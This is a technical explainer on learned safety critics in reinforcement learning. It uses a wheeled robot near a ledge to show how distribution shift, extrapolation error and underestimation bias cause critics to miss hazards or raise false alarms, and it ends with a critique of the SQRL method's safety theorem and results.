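# How learned safety critics fail under distribution shift

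## What a safety critic is and how it can be wrong

A safety critic is a learned function that predicts whether taking a given action in a given situation will lead to harm later. It is used in reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or control software, improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. On a physical machine, some of the errors cause damage. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) points out that it is much easier to recognise a failure once it has happened, such as a robot falling, than to specify all the conditions that lead to it. The paper's agent therefore learns to predict failures from experience, and then refuses actions that seem likely to lead to them.

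A critic learns from limited experience, so an agent may use it to evaluate states and actions that the training data hardly covers. This difference between the training data and the situations met in use is called distribution shift. Under shift, a critic can fail to flag a hazard, or it can flag so many actions as unsafe that the agent gets nothing done.

### A robot near a ledge

Suppose a wheeled robot works on a raised platform with an open ledge on one side. Its *state* describes its situation at one instant, including its distance from the ledge, speed, heading and perhaps a camera image. An *action* is a motor command. In a *transition*, the robot takes an action in one state and arrives in the next, and the floor and the motors determine how probable each next state is. The *policy*, written π, is the robot's rule for choosing actions, often with some randomness. A *discount factor*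 γ, between 0 and 1, gives an event t steps from now the weight γ<sup>t</sup>, so later events count for less. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives these standard definitions in full. The critic learns from a *replay buffer*, which stores the robot's past transitions and whether each ended in a fall.

### Three quantities a critic can predict

The most direct thing to predict is the probability of failure. Let I(s) equal 1 if the robot has fallen in state s and 0 otherwise. Srinivasan and colleagues define the critic by

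$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\right],$$

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy picks there, and 𝔼 is the average over chance. An equation of this form, which expresses the value now through the value one step later, is a Bellman backup. The factor (1 − I(s)) makes failure the end of the episode: nothing after a fall counts, so the prediction stays between 0 and 1. High values mean danger. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use the same backup for robot arms.

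If γ is 0.9 and the robot drives straight at the ledge, the critic's correct value is 0.9 one step from the edge, 0.81 two steps away and 0.35 ten steps away. The fall is certain in every case, so the output is a probability only in a discounted sense. The value also depends on the policy, which is why it carries the superscript π. If the robot is two steps from the edge and drives forward, the value is 0.81 under a policy that keeps going and 0 under a policy that always backs away at the last moment. A correct prediction for one policy can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the state, the action and the floor are the same.

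Discounting also rules out a critic that outputs 1, meaning unsafe, for every state-action pair. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) drops the discount and treats safety as yes or no, so that a pair is unsafe if the robot has already failed or will fail later. This is a natural definition of safety, but the undiscounted equation has several solutions, including the critic that outputs 1 everywhere. With γ below 1, that critic is no longer a solution, because a pair that has not yet failed would need a value of both 1 and γ.

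Training pushes the left side of the backup towards the right side, which contains the critic's own prediction for the next state. Learning from its own predictions in this way is called bootstrapping. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that these predictions are poor early in training and their errors spread from state to state; learning from complete runs avoids that, but the targets are noisier and each run must end before the critic can learn from it. If the buffer holds nothing like the pair (s′, a′), the critic's prediction for it is a guess, which bootstrapping spreads to other states. The resulting mistake is called extrapolation error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) takes its labels directly from recorded runs, based on whether the robot stayed up for the next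 H steps. A fall at step H + 1 therefore does not affect the label. The critic in this paper scores safety, so its low values mean danger.

A second kind of critic predicts expected cumulative cost. Here the designer attaches a cost c to each transition, separate from the reward, as OpenAI's *Safety Gym* recommends. For the robot this might be 1 for every step with a wheel over a warning line. The critic's backup is

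$$Q^{\pi}_{C}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[c(s,a,s') + \gamma\,Q^{\pi}_{C}(s',a')\right],$$

and the policy must keep its expected total, counted from the start, at or below a budget d. High values again mean danger, though only relative to the budget. The two critics are closely related: *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that if the only cost is a single 1 at failure, the expected total cost over a run equals the probability of failing in it. With other costs they come apart. A robot that incurs no cost on nine runs and 50 on the tenth averages 5 (ignoring the discount) and so meets a budget of 5. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, regard this tolerance as the main drawback of budgets, and add that choosing the figure takes tuning or prior familiarity with the environment.

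The reachability value comes from control theory and works with distances. Let h(s) be the safety margin, here the metres between the robot and the ledge, negative once it has gone over. The value of a state is the worst margin that the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{t \ge 0}\,h(s_t), \qquad V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\right\}.$$

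In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025), a value of zero or below means danger. Suppose the robot is moving towards the ledge and needs half a metre to brake. At 0.8 metres from the edge, its value is +0.3. At 0.4 metres, its value is −0.1 because no action can keep it on the platform, even though it is still there.

Exact computation of this value becomes exponentially harder as the state gains dimensions, and Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit of the grid methods at about six. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the value learnable from samples by adding a discount:

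$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\,\min\left\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\right\}.$$

The critic scores an action by the value of the state it leads to. The discount mixes in the present margin, which can hide a hazard. With a margin of 0.4 and a next-state value of −0.1, a γ of 0.9 gives −0.05, but a γ of 0.5 gives +0.15, so the critic rates a doomed robot as safe. Chen and colleagues describe the usual precaution, which is to raise γ towards 1 during training.

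Reachability critics differ between papers in two ways that regularly confuse readers. Chen and colleagues and Ganai and colleagues flip the sign, so that positive values mean violation. Papers also differ in whether they compute the value for the best available actions or for one fixed policy. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, define both and note that the states from which a given policy stays safe are a subset of those from which some policy could. A robot with a clumsy braking routine may therefore fall from a state whose best-action value is well above zero. The best-action value has the advantage of not changing when the task policy does, but it protects only a robot that has good evasive actions available. Tabbara and colleagues warn that a learned value may differ from what the learned safe policy achieves.

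### From a prediction to a refusal

The robot uses a threshold to turn the critic's output into a decision. With a failure-probability critic, it refuses any action whose predicted risk exceeds some ε. If γ is 0.9, the robot that drives straight at the ledge stops six steps from the edge when ε is 0.5 and fifteen steps away when ε is 0.2. On a small platform, stopping fifteen steps away may rule out most useful work. A cost critic needs a limit on predicted cost, and a reachability critic has a natural threshold at zero, to which a cautious designer adds a margin.

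A safety filter runs this check on every proposed action and must also supply an alternative when it rejects one. Srinivasan and colleagues sample several candidate actions, discard those above the threshold, and use the least risky one if none remain. Shithil and Liu hand control to a separate recovery policy that steers the robot back to safer states. Ju and colleagues change the proposed action just enough for their critic to accept it. All of these methods need a well-chosen threshold, and conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing one from held-out examples.

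### Misses and false alarms

A critic with a threshold can classify an unsafe action as safe (a *miss*) or a safe action as unsafe (a *false alarm*). Suppose the robot proposes 1,000 actions near the ledge, and 50 of them would lead to a fall.

| | Would lead to a fall | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Critic refuses | 40 (caught) | 95 (false alarms) |
| Critic allows | 10 (misses) | 855 (passed) |

The *true positive rate* is the share of unsafe cases that the critic catches, 40 of 50 or 80%. The *true negative rate* is the share of safe cases that it passes, 855 of 950 or 90%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of the two, 85%. Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 judgements that are right, is 89.5%, but it is a poor guide here. A critic that never refused anything would score 95% on plain accuracy and 50% on balanced accuracy, the same as a coin toss. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always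 Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) likewise warns that a predictor for agents built on language models can miss much of the risk and still have high accuracy when most cases are safe.

If its errors were independent, a critic that catches 80% of unsafe actions would have about a 1% chance of catching all twenty that a robot proposed in a day. It also refuses many safe actions. Only 40 of the 135 refusals in the table were warranted, so the robot gives up more than two safe actions for every dangerous one it avoids.

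Published figures need careful reading because authors define "positive" differently. In the guardrails paper, a false positive is a false alarm. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), the false-positive rate is the share of unsafe steps that the critic passed as feasible, so a false positive is a miss. The same paper points out that whether a step counts as unsafe depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the measured errors are due partly to the critic and partly to the policy. When a robot is in operation, a miss may become obvious because the robot falls off the platform, but a false alarm goes unnoticed because the filter replaces the action and nobody learns that it would have been safe.

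### Where the shift comes from

The robot's own policy changes as it learns. It drives faster and passes closer to the ledge, while much of the buffer still describes its early, hesitant driving. For a critic tied to a policy, this changes both the inputs it receives and the correct outputs. A critic that still describes the earlier policy is a *stale critic*. The filter also changes which states the robot visits, because each refusal sends it somewhere its unfiltered policy would not have gone. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that their own method collects calibration data under one switching rule and deploys another, which may lead to different states.

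The task or the starting states can also change. For example, a robot that used to patrol the middle of the platform may now have to fetch crates from the rim. The floor is the same, and every state-action pair has the same risk as before under any fixed policy, but the critic now has to estimate risk in a region where it has little data.

A change in the dynamics or the sensors is worse, because it makes the old data misleading even where they are plentiful. Rain makes the floor slick, a heavy crate lengthens the braking distance, or dust on the camera makes the ledge look farther away than it is. The buffer may hold thousands of successful stops from 0.8 metres, but if they were all on a dry floor, thousands more like them would not help. In practice, these changes often occur together. Srinivasan and colleagues, for instance, allow the training task and the later task to differ in dynamics,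 reward and starting states at the same time.

### Uncertainty that data can reduce

A predicted risk of 0.1 can mean two different things. The robot may have crossed a damp patch hundreds of times and slid off on one crossing in ten. Or it may never have been to a mossy corner, and 0.1 is just what the network happens to output there. On the damp patch, the outcome of each crossing is random. The standard error of the estimated rate falls from 3 percentage points with 100 crossings to 0.3 with 10,000, but the robot still slides off one time in ten. The extra data reduces only the *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from lack of data. In the mossy corner, nearly all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

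A critic that outputs a single number cannot distinguish these cases. Shithil and Liu's critic therefore outputs two, a risk and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and their filter intervenes if either is too high. This handles the mossy corner if the uncertainty estimate is reliable in places missing from the critic's training data. It is less clear whether this handles the rain. If the robot's state doesn't include whether the floor is wet, a position 0.8 metres from the ledge resembles the training data, and the critic may output the wrong risk with low uncertainty.

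## Why critics misjudge actions missing from their data

The term "extrapolation error" comes from an experiment on reward rather than safety. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms in the late 2010s were "off-policy", meaning they could in principle learn from transitions produced by any policy. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) tested this with an agent that learned only from a fixed dataset, a setup now known as offline reinforcement learning. Their critic predicted future reward, so its harmful errors were overestimates. A safety critic's harmful errors arise in the same way, but they are underestimates of risk.

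### An agent that failed on another agent's data

The experiment used DDPG, a 2015 algorithm that trains a critic together with a policy that chooses the actions the critic scores highest. The main task was to make a simulated one-legged robot hop forward. One DDPG agent collected data in the simulator, and a second learned from those data without acting.

Fujimoto and colleagues varied how the first agent collected the data. In the "final buffer" setting, the first agent trained for a million steps with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the second agent then learned from all the stored data. In the "imitation" setting, a fully trained agent supplied a million transitions of expert behaviour. In the "concurrent" setting, both agents trained at the same time on the same growing buffer.

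In all these settings the second agent performed much worse than the first. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and data, yet the gap appeared in every trial. With expert data, the second agent soon chose actions that the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. The estimates were unstable even with the large and varied final buffer.

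The paper's proposed remedy provides the best evidence about the cause. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) generates candidate actions that resemble the recorded ones, uses another network to alter each candidate by at most Φ, and picks the candidate with the highest predicted value. It matched or beat the data-collecting policy in every task. When Fujimoto and colleagues raised Φ on the expert data, so that the policy could move further from the recorded actions, performance dropped and the value estimates became less stable.

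These results are old, and DDPG without safeguards is no longer a serious way to learn offline, but the problem was not limited to one robot. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) repeated the test on Atari video games, and the existing algorithms did worse than both the policy that had collected the data and a standard agent that learned by playing the games itself.

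### How the error reaches earlier states

A bootstrapped target takes the next state s′ from the buffer but the next action a′ from the policy being trained, which may select an action that the buffer does not contain at s′.

Suppose an operator supervised data collection for the robot near the ledge and always reversed it one step before the edge. The buffer then has many transitions in which the robot drives forward from each position between ten and two steps away, but none in which it drives forward from one step away. A failure-probability critic is trained on this buffer for a policy that keeps driving forward. With γ at 0.9, the correct values again run from 0.9 at one step from the edge to 0.35 at ten. If the network happens to output 0 for driving forward at one step, the target at two steps is 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the targets at three through ten steps are then also 0. The critic is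 wrong at all ten positions even though the buffer covers nine of them. More recordings of those nine would only make it fit the wrong targets more closely.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a critic stored as a table, a missing state-action pair keeps its initial value forever. A neural network instead estimates the pair's value from what it learned about other pairs. Its output at the missing pair is quite likely to be near 0, because driving forward was safe everywhere the buffer recorded it.

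A method can misjudge missing actions even when the data contains only optimal behaviour. The same paper describes a world with two states and two actions, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for taking one of the actions in the first state and nothing otherwise. In the dataset, the agent takes the rewarded action in the first state, then the other action to return from the second. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, estimates an action's value from recorded examples of that action. Because each action has only one example, the method gives it the same value in both states. It therefore picks the rewarded action even in the second state, where that action earns nothing.

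If a critic overrates an unfamiliar action, an agent learning online can try the action, store the worse-than-predicted result, and use it to improve the estimate. An agent learning offline can't try the action, so it never gets that result. For a safety critic, correcting the error online is also dangerous, since the robot learns that driving forward was unsafe by going over the ledge.

How large can the accumulated error become? Let δ(s, a) be the amount by which the trained critic differs from its own backup at a given pair, and let e(s, a) be its total error, the prediction minus the true value. Subtracting the true Bellman equation from the critic's version leaves

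$$e(s,a) = \delta(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[e(s',a')\right].$$

Suppose that |δ| is at most η at every pair, and call the largest total error M. The right-hand side can never exceed η + γM in size, so M ≤ η + γM, which rearranges to

$$M \le \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

If every backup introduces a discrepancy of η, the contributions along a run are η + γη + γ²η and so on, which add up to η/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, as in the 2018 experiments, the multiplier is 100, so a discrepancy of 0.001 can grow into an error of 0.1. Fujimoto and colleagues derive an equation of this form for critics stored as tables, where the local error comes from the difference between outcome frequencies in the buffer and the true probabilities, weighted by how much those outcomes matter.

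The formula gives a worst case, which requires the local errors to share a sign. If their signs vary at random, many of them cancel. A more serious limitation is that training keeps δ small only at recorded pairs. In the ledge example, δ is 0 at the nine recorded positions and −0.9 at the missing one. With η at 0.9, the formula allows an error of up to 9. The critic's estimate is of a quantity between 0 and 1, so the formula is not useful here.

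### Why the lowest estimate tends to be too low

Errors that average zero would do limited harm if the agent chose its actions without looking at the estimates. In fact it prefers actions that look good, and among equally good actions, those with the most flattering errors look best. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result for reward critics: maximisation selects the optimistic error, and bootstrapping then passes it on. A safety critic has the same problem with the direction reversed. If each estimate Q̂(a) equals the true risk Q(a) plus an error that averages zero, then

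$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \hat{Q}(a)\right] \le \min_a Q(a).$$

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses this inequality to explain why cost critics underestimate cost. The minimum can come from a backup that takes the lowest predicted cost over the next actions, or from an algorithm that trains the policy to lower the critic's output. A safety filter has a similar effect when it samples several candidate actions and keeps the ones with low predicted risk.

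Suppose a filter compares candidate actions that all have a true risk of 0.2, and refuses any action whose risk the critic estimates to be above 0.05. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. With a correct critic, the filter would refuse every candidate and hand over to a recovery policy.

| Candidates | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that at least one passes |
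|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.046 | 50% |
| 100 | −0.05 | 99.9% |

With 10 candidates, the lowest estimate is below the threshold on average. With 100, it averages below zero, which is impossible for a probability. If the critic clips its output at zero, the lowest estimate will be exactly zero about nine times in ten. The actual risk is still 0.2, so considering more candidates makes the filter more likely to approve a dangerous action.

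Uneven data coverage makes this worse. Suppose the critic's error has a standard deviation of 0.02 for nine familiar candidates and 0.2 for a tenth that is missing from the data. Every candidate's true risk is again 0.2. A familiar candidate has practically no chance of scoring below 0.05, while the unfamiliar one does so 23% of the time. Almost every approval therefore goes to the action the critic has the least information about.

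If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the lowest of 10 estimates averages 0.2 − 0.154√(1 − ρ). This average is 0.123 when ρ is 0.75 and 0.2 when ρ is 1, where choosing the lowest no longer causes any bias. However, when ρ is 1, all 10 candidates would pass together in about 7% of states, and sampling more of them would not reveal the mistake. A network whose output varies smoothly tends to make similar errors on similar actions, so 10 small variations on one steering angle are probably closer to full correlation than 10 angles spread over the full range.

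Overestimates of cost do not spread as far as underestimates. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy tends to avoid actions with high cost estimates, which limits how much an overestimate influences later updates. The robot still loses some useful actions, and it may never gather evidence that they were safe.

If a reward critic overrates every action by the same amount, the best action still ranks first. But a safety critic's output has to be compared with a fixed threshold or budget, so a uniform error of −0.15 turns some refusals into approvals even if the ranking is perfect.

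### Evidence from cost critics

Gao and colleagues measured the bias while training two established algorithms for learning under a cost budget. They compared the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low across several simulated environments. Adding a fixed constant to the estimates did not solve the problem, and the researchers saw more violations with a constant of 5 than with 3. Their own method, which raises the estimate only near remembered unsafe states, brought the bias close to zero.

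These agents were still collecting data, so the results show that underestimation can persist even when new data could correct it. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) also give underestimated cost as one reason why algorithms that reuse old data often produce unsafe policies. These algorithms typically maximise predicted reward minus a multiple of predicted cost, which favours actions with overestimated reward and underestimated cost. Changes in the policy since the critic was last fitted to its data may separately cause some of the underestimation in these settings.

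In the clearest recent test on fixed datasets, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, removed all the unsafe data from datasets for 17 tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In twelve tasks a robot navigates among hazards, and in five it must keep to a speed limit. The remaining data still included states that were safe at the time but from which a violation was unavoidable, like the moment just before an operator catches a robot that is about to hit something.

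They then trained several methods on these data. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and has no critic. FISOR learns a reachability critic. CCAC learns a cost critic with deliberately conservative estimates. PROCO, the paper's own addition, can be combined with FISOR. They scaled reward so that the lowest return in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1, and counted a cost of 1 or less as safe.

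| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

FISOR's failure does not require noise or selection. If no recorded state violates the constraint, a critic that outputs "safe" for every state and action satisfies all of its training targets exactly. Xue and colleagues also plotted FISOR's critic on a task in which a four-legged robot runs around a circle without crossing two boundaries. They found that the critic could not distinguish states with a safe way out from states without one.

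CCAC's average cost is less informative than it looks because one task, with a cost of 97, accounts for much of it. The other sixteen tasks average about 7.3. CCAC was safe on three tasks, but its reward on all three was zero or negative, no better than the worst run in the dataset.

These figures measure the costs of finished policies, which can be unsafe for reasons other than their critics. Behaviour cloning had no critic and was unsafe in every task. FISOR's cost was more than twice that of behaviour cloning, which is consistent with a critic that fails to restrain the policy's pursuit of reward, but the comparison does not isolate the critic's error.

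The PROCO result also needs some care, because PROCO had information about danger that the plain version of FISOR lacked, and it gave up most of FISOR's reward. A large language model turns a written description of the hazard into a cost function, which PROCO checks against 100 real unsafe samples. PROCO then uses a learned model of the robot's motion to simulate runs that end in violations. When Xue and colleagues restored all of the unsafe data, adding PROCO became a trade-off between reward and safety instead of a clear improvement. This fits the view that the missing examples of danger caused most of FISOR's trouble.

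### When the critic's guess is good enough

Critics can estimate some unseen actions accurately. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on just 5,000 steps of completely random behaviour in each of two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. It learned both because the spaces of states and actions were small enough for random behaviour to cover them. The paper also proves that, in a deterministic environment, a critic stored as a table has no extrapolation error for a policy that uses only recorded state-action pairs. One example of each pair is enough in that case, but infinitely many may be needed if outcomes are random.

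A critic can interpolate between recorded actions. In *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and its Neighborhood*, Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) study reward critics at points inside the convex hull of the data (the region reached by blending recorded points) and within a limited distance outside it. For an idealised, very wide network, they bound how far the critic's output at an unseen point can differ from its output at the nearest recorded point. The bound grows with the distance between the two points. Their algorithm trains the estimate for an unseen action towards that of a recorded neighbour. They consider such generalisation risky far from the data.

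Their argument also depends on neighbouring actions having similar true values, which can fail near a hazard. Suppose the buffer shows the robot safely steering 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right of a pillar. Driving straight ahead is halfway between these actions, well inside the convex hull, so a critic that interpolates smoothly will rate it as safe, even though the robot would hit the pillar. Interpolation is more trustworthy in the middle of an empty platform, where a small change in steering has little effect on the risk.

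Most offline methods are designed to avoid relying on such guesses. *SMAC* (2026) lists the usual options: train the policy to stay close to the data, restrict which actions can enter the target, or lower the predicted value of unfamiliar actions. For a safety critic, the last option means raising the predicted risk or cost, as *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) does for unsafe and unfamiliar state-action pairs.

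Keeping the learned policy close to the data limits the damage from a critic's errors, though formal guarantees can be very loose. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng et al., 2025) proves that the learned policy's expected cost exceeds that of the data-collecting policy by at most an amount proportional to √(2κ)/(1 − γ)², where κ limits the divergence between the two policies and γ is the discount factor. With a maximum cost of 1 per step, a γ of 0.99 and a κ of 0.01, the bound permits an excess of over 1,400, even though the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The two policies would have to be almost identical for the bound to be useful to a designer.

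*V-OCBF* (2025) applies the second option, restricting the target, to a safety filter learned from recorded data. The target should reflect the best action available at each state, but a search over all actions would include untried ones. The method therefore uses expectile regression, which averages over recorded outcomes but gives more weight to the better ones. An adjustable parameter sets how much more weight they get. A plain average would also avoid untried actions, but it would reproduce the habits of whoever collected the data and make the filter overly cautious.

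Restricting the target stops bad guesses from spreading through the critic during training, but it does not determine what a critic that scores individual actions will output for an action missing from its data. A filter has to evaluate any action the task policy proposes, so a robot whose critic is accurate on every recorded action can still drive off a ledge the first time its policy proposes an unrecorded action.

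## A critic trained on one task and used on another: SQRL

A designer can reduce the number of unrecorded actions by first letting the robot fail where failures do little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues built their 2020 method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), on this idea. The critic learns to recognize dangerous actions on one task, then filters the agent's actions while the agent learns another. The paper includes a theorem about what the data from the first task must cover for the second to be safe. Shithil and Liu still used a critic of this type as a baseline in 2026.

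### One critic for two tasks

SQRL begins with a pre-training task, where failures are tolerable because the robot moves slowly, a person stands by, or the robot is simulated. The agent learns a policy for this task and a critic that predicts the discounted probability of failure. It then trains the policy further, or fine-tunes it, on the target task, where failures matter. Both tasks have the same states, actions and definition of failure.

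During fine-tuning, the critic masks the policy's actions. If Q̂ is the critic's prediction and ε the threshold, the filtered policy π̄ is

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{p(s)} \ \text{ when } \hat{Q}(s,a) \le \varepsilon, \qquad \bar{\pi}(a \mid s) = 0 \ \text{ when } \hat{Q}(s,a) > \varepsilon.$$

p(s) is the probability that the original policy π picks an action that passes in state s, and dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The filtered policy keeps the relative probabilities of the actions that pass and never takes the others. If no sampled action passes, the agent takes the least risky one. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that this typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could earn in the rest of the episode.

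Because masking alone does not stop the policy from proposing dangerous actions, fine-tuning adds ν(ε − Q̂(s, a)) to the policy's objective, with a weight ν that training adjusts. This term lowers the score of risky actions, so the policy should propose fewer of them over time. In Srinivasan and colleagues' pseudocode, fine-tuning updates the policy and the weights in its objective but not the critic, so everything the critic has learned about danger comes from the pre-training task.

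The designer also has to choose the threshold and the discount factor during pre-training, because trying out values on the target task would be unsafe. The defaults are a threshold ε of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.7. With these values, a correct critic lets the robot drive straight at the ledge until it is six steps away, because 0.7<sup>7</sup> is about 0.08, which is below the threshold, and 0.7<sup>6</sup> is about 0.12, which is above it.

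### Failures without reckless data

A critic needs examples of failure, and an untrained policy produces many. Srinivasan and colleagues train the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which keeps it exploring by rewarding it for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. But they warn that a critic trained on all of this experience may become too pessimistic. It will rate a cautious action as dangerous if the data show the agent doing something reckless soon afterwards.

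Suppose the robot is one step from the ledge and reverses. With γ at 0.7, the discounted risk of reversing is 0.12 if the robot's policy then moves forward or backward with equal probability, and 0.004 if the policy drives forward only one time in ten. Both numbers are correct for their own policies, but with a threshold of 0.1, a critic that has learned the first number would classify reversing away from the ledge as unsafe.

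SQRL therefore uses two replay buffers. The agent first acts without the filter, and these transitions go into a large buffer that trains the policy. It then runs several complete episodes with the filter on, and these go into a smaller buffer that trains the critic. In the smaller buffer, a safe action is mostly followed by more safe behaviour, so the critic learns how risky an action is when the agent keeps acting safely afterwards.

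The implementation departs from this plan by sampling the next action a′ in the critic's training targets from the unfiltered policy. It does this because the critic overestimates risk so much early in training that it would reject most safe actions. The targets therefore describe a policy that never acts without the filter in practice. This probably raises the critic's risk estimates, since the unfiltered policy is usually riskier than the filtered one.

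During pre-training, the agent also takes risks to learn where the boundary between safe and unsafe actions is. It samples several actions and picks one whose predicted risk is just below the threshold. If the predictions are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.3, it takes the action at 0.09. A fall would show that the critic's boundary is wrong, whereas another safe run at 0.01 would provide very little information. This method's weakness is that it relies on the current critic to identify actions near the boundary. If the critic gives a deadly action a risk of 0.01, the method will tend to skip that action, and the agent has to discover the mistake through ordinary exploration.

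Another drawback of a small buffer of recent runs is that it loses examples of failure as the policy improves and fails less often. Ju and colleagues argue that a critic would then forget earlier failures, so they keep unsafe samples in a separate long-term buffer and draw a fixed share of every training batch from it. But those old failures come from old policies, and Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to keep such data away from the critic. Neither paper compares the two designs.

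### What the safety theorem assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. The proof rests on four assumptions, to which it helps to give short names:

1. *Accuracy:* after pre-training, the critic gives the true discounted failure probability for every state-action pair the agent has experienced.
2. *No small risks:* an action either cannot lead directly to a failure or does so with a probability above ε.
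3. *Coverage:* the pre-training data cover all the states and actions that the agent meets during fine-tuning.
4. *A way out:* in every state that is not itself a failure, some action has a non-zero chance of leading to another such state.

The paper says explicitly that these assumptions apply to the analysis and not to the experiments.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a filtered policy had a discounted failure probability above ε. It would have to take some action whose true risk is above ε. By accuracy and coverage, the critic's prediction for that action equals its true risk, so the prediction is also above ε. But the filter gives such actions zero probability, so the policy cannot have taken it.

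Now suppose that in pre-training the robot drove slowly near the ledge and fast only in the middle of the platform. It can stop within one step when it is slow but needs three steps when it is fast. The target task rewards speed, so the robot is soon driving fast three steps from the edge. If it keeps going, it will fall on the third step, and the true risk is 0.7<sup>3</sup>, or 0.34. The critic's training data include slow driving at this distance and fast driving in the middle, both safe, but no fast driving this close to the edge, so the critic might well output 0.02. The filter then allows the action, and one step later the robot can no longer stop in time.

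The proof fails where it replaces the true risk with the critic's prediction. The true risk is above ε and the prediction is below it, so there is no contradiction. The pre-training data include every speed and every distance, but the theorem requires every combination of the two. If fine-tuning leaves the critic unchanged, the critic will still output 0.02 the next time the robot comes to this point. The policy may still learn to avoid that point, because a fall ends the episode and reduces the reward.

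Coverage is the hardest of the four assumptions to satisfy, because the target task is meant to make the agent do something new. It also can't be checked in advance, because nobody knows which states the agent will meet until the policy has changed. In one experiment, a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom rotates a cube. If each degree of freedom had only two settings, there would be 16.8 million combinations, far more than the agent could visit in its million steps of pre-training. Most of these combinations never come up, and a network can interpolate between the others, but the theorem does not account for interpolation. Srinivasan and colleagues recognise the problem and list out-of-distribution queries to the critic as future work.

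Missing data can also cause false alarms. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a safety filter for a simulated car, trained on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The filter classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to avoid a collision. Such a filter would still satisfy the theorem, which sets no requirement for how much of the task the agent completes.

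Even with good coverage, a critic can satisfy the accuracy assumption and be wrong about the target task. The paper defines the critic's correct value using the dynamics of the pre-training task, but allows the target task to have different dynamics, and none of the four assumptions rules this out. If a dry floor becomes slippery, a critic that was exactly right about the dry floor still satisfies the assumption but is wrong about the slippery one.

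Small risks matter because they add up. If the robot has a 4% chance of slipping off the platform at every step, whatever it does, the correct value of the critic at a γ of 0.7 is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.04}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.96} \approx 0.085.$$

This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the filter lets every action through, although the robot has a 98% chance of falling within 100 steps. The theorem's conclusion still holds because it concerns the discounted probability, and discounting at 0.7 gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next ten steps. The assumption requires any direct risk of failure to be either zero or above 10%, which excludes this example, but risks of 1% or 4% are common on real robots because their motors and sensors are noisy.

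The assumption that there is always a way out fails for anything with momentum, such as a robot too close to the ledge to brake. It is also too weak for the filter, because an action with a 1% chance of staying on the platform satisfies it, but a correct critic would rate that action too risky to pass. When no action passes, the masked policy is undefined, and the agent falls back on the least risky action, whose risk may still be far above the threshold.

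### Results on the new tasks

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments. In the navigation environment, a noisy agent walks to a goal either over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer route around them. In the second, a four-legged robot runs without falling. In the third, the hand turns a cube without dropping it. The paper gives the following changes for the robot tasks:

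| Task | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running speed | 0.3 m/s | 0.4 m/s | +33% |
| Foot friction | 1.0 | 1.25 | +25% |
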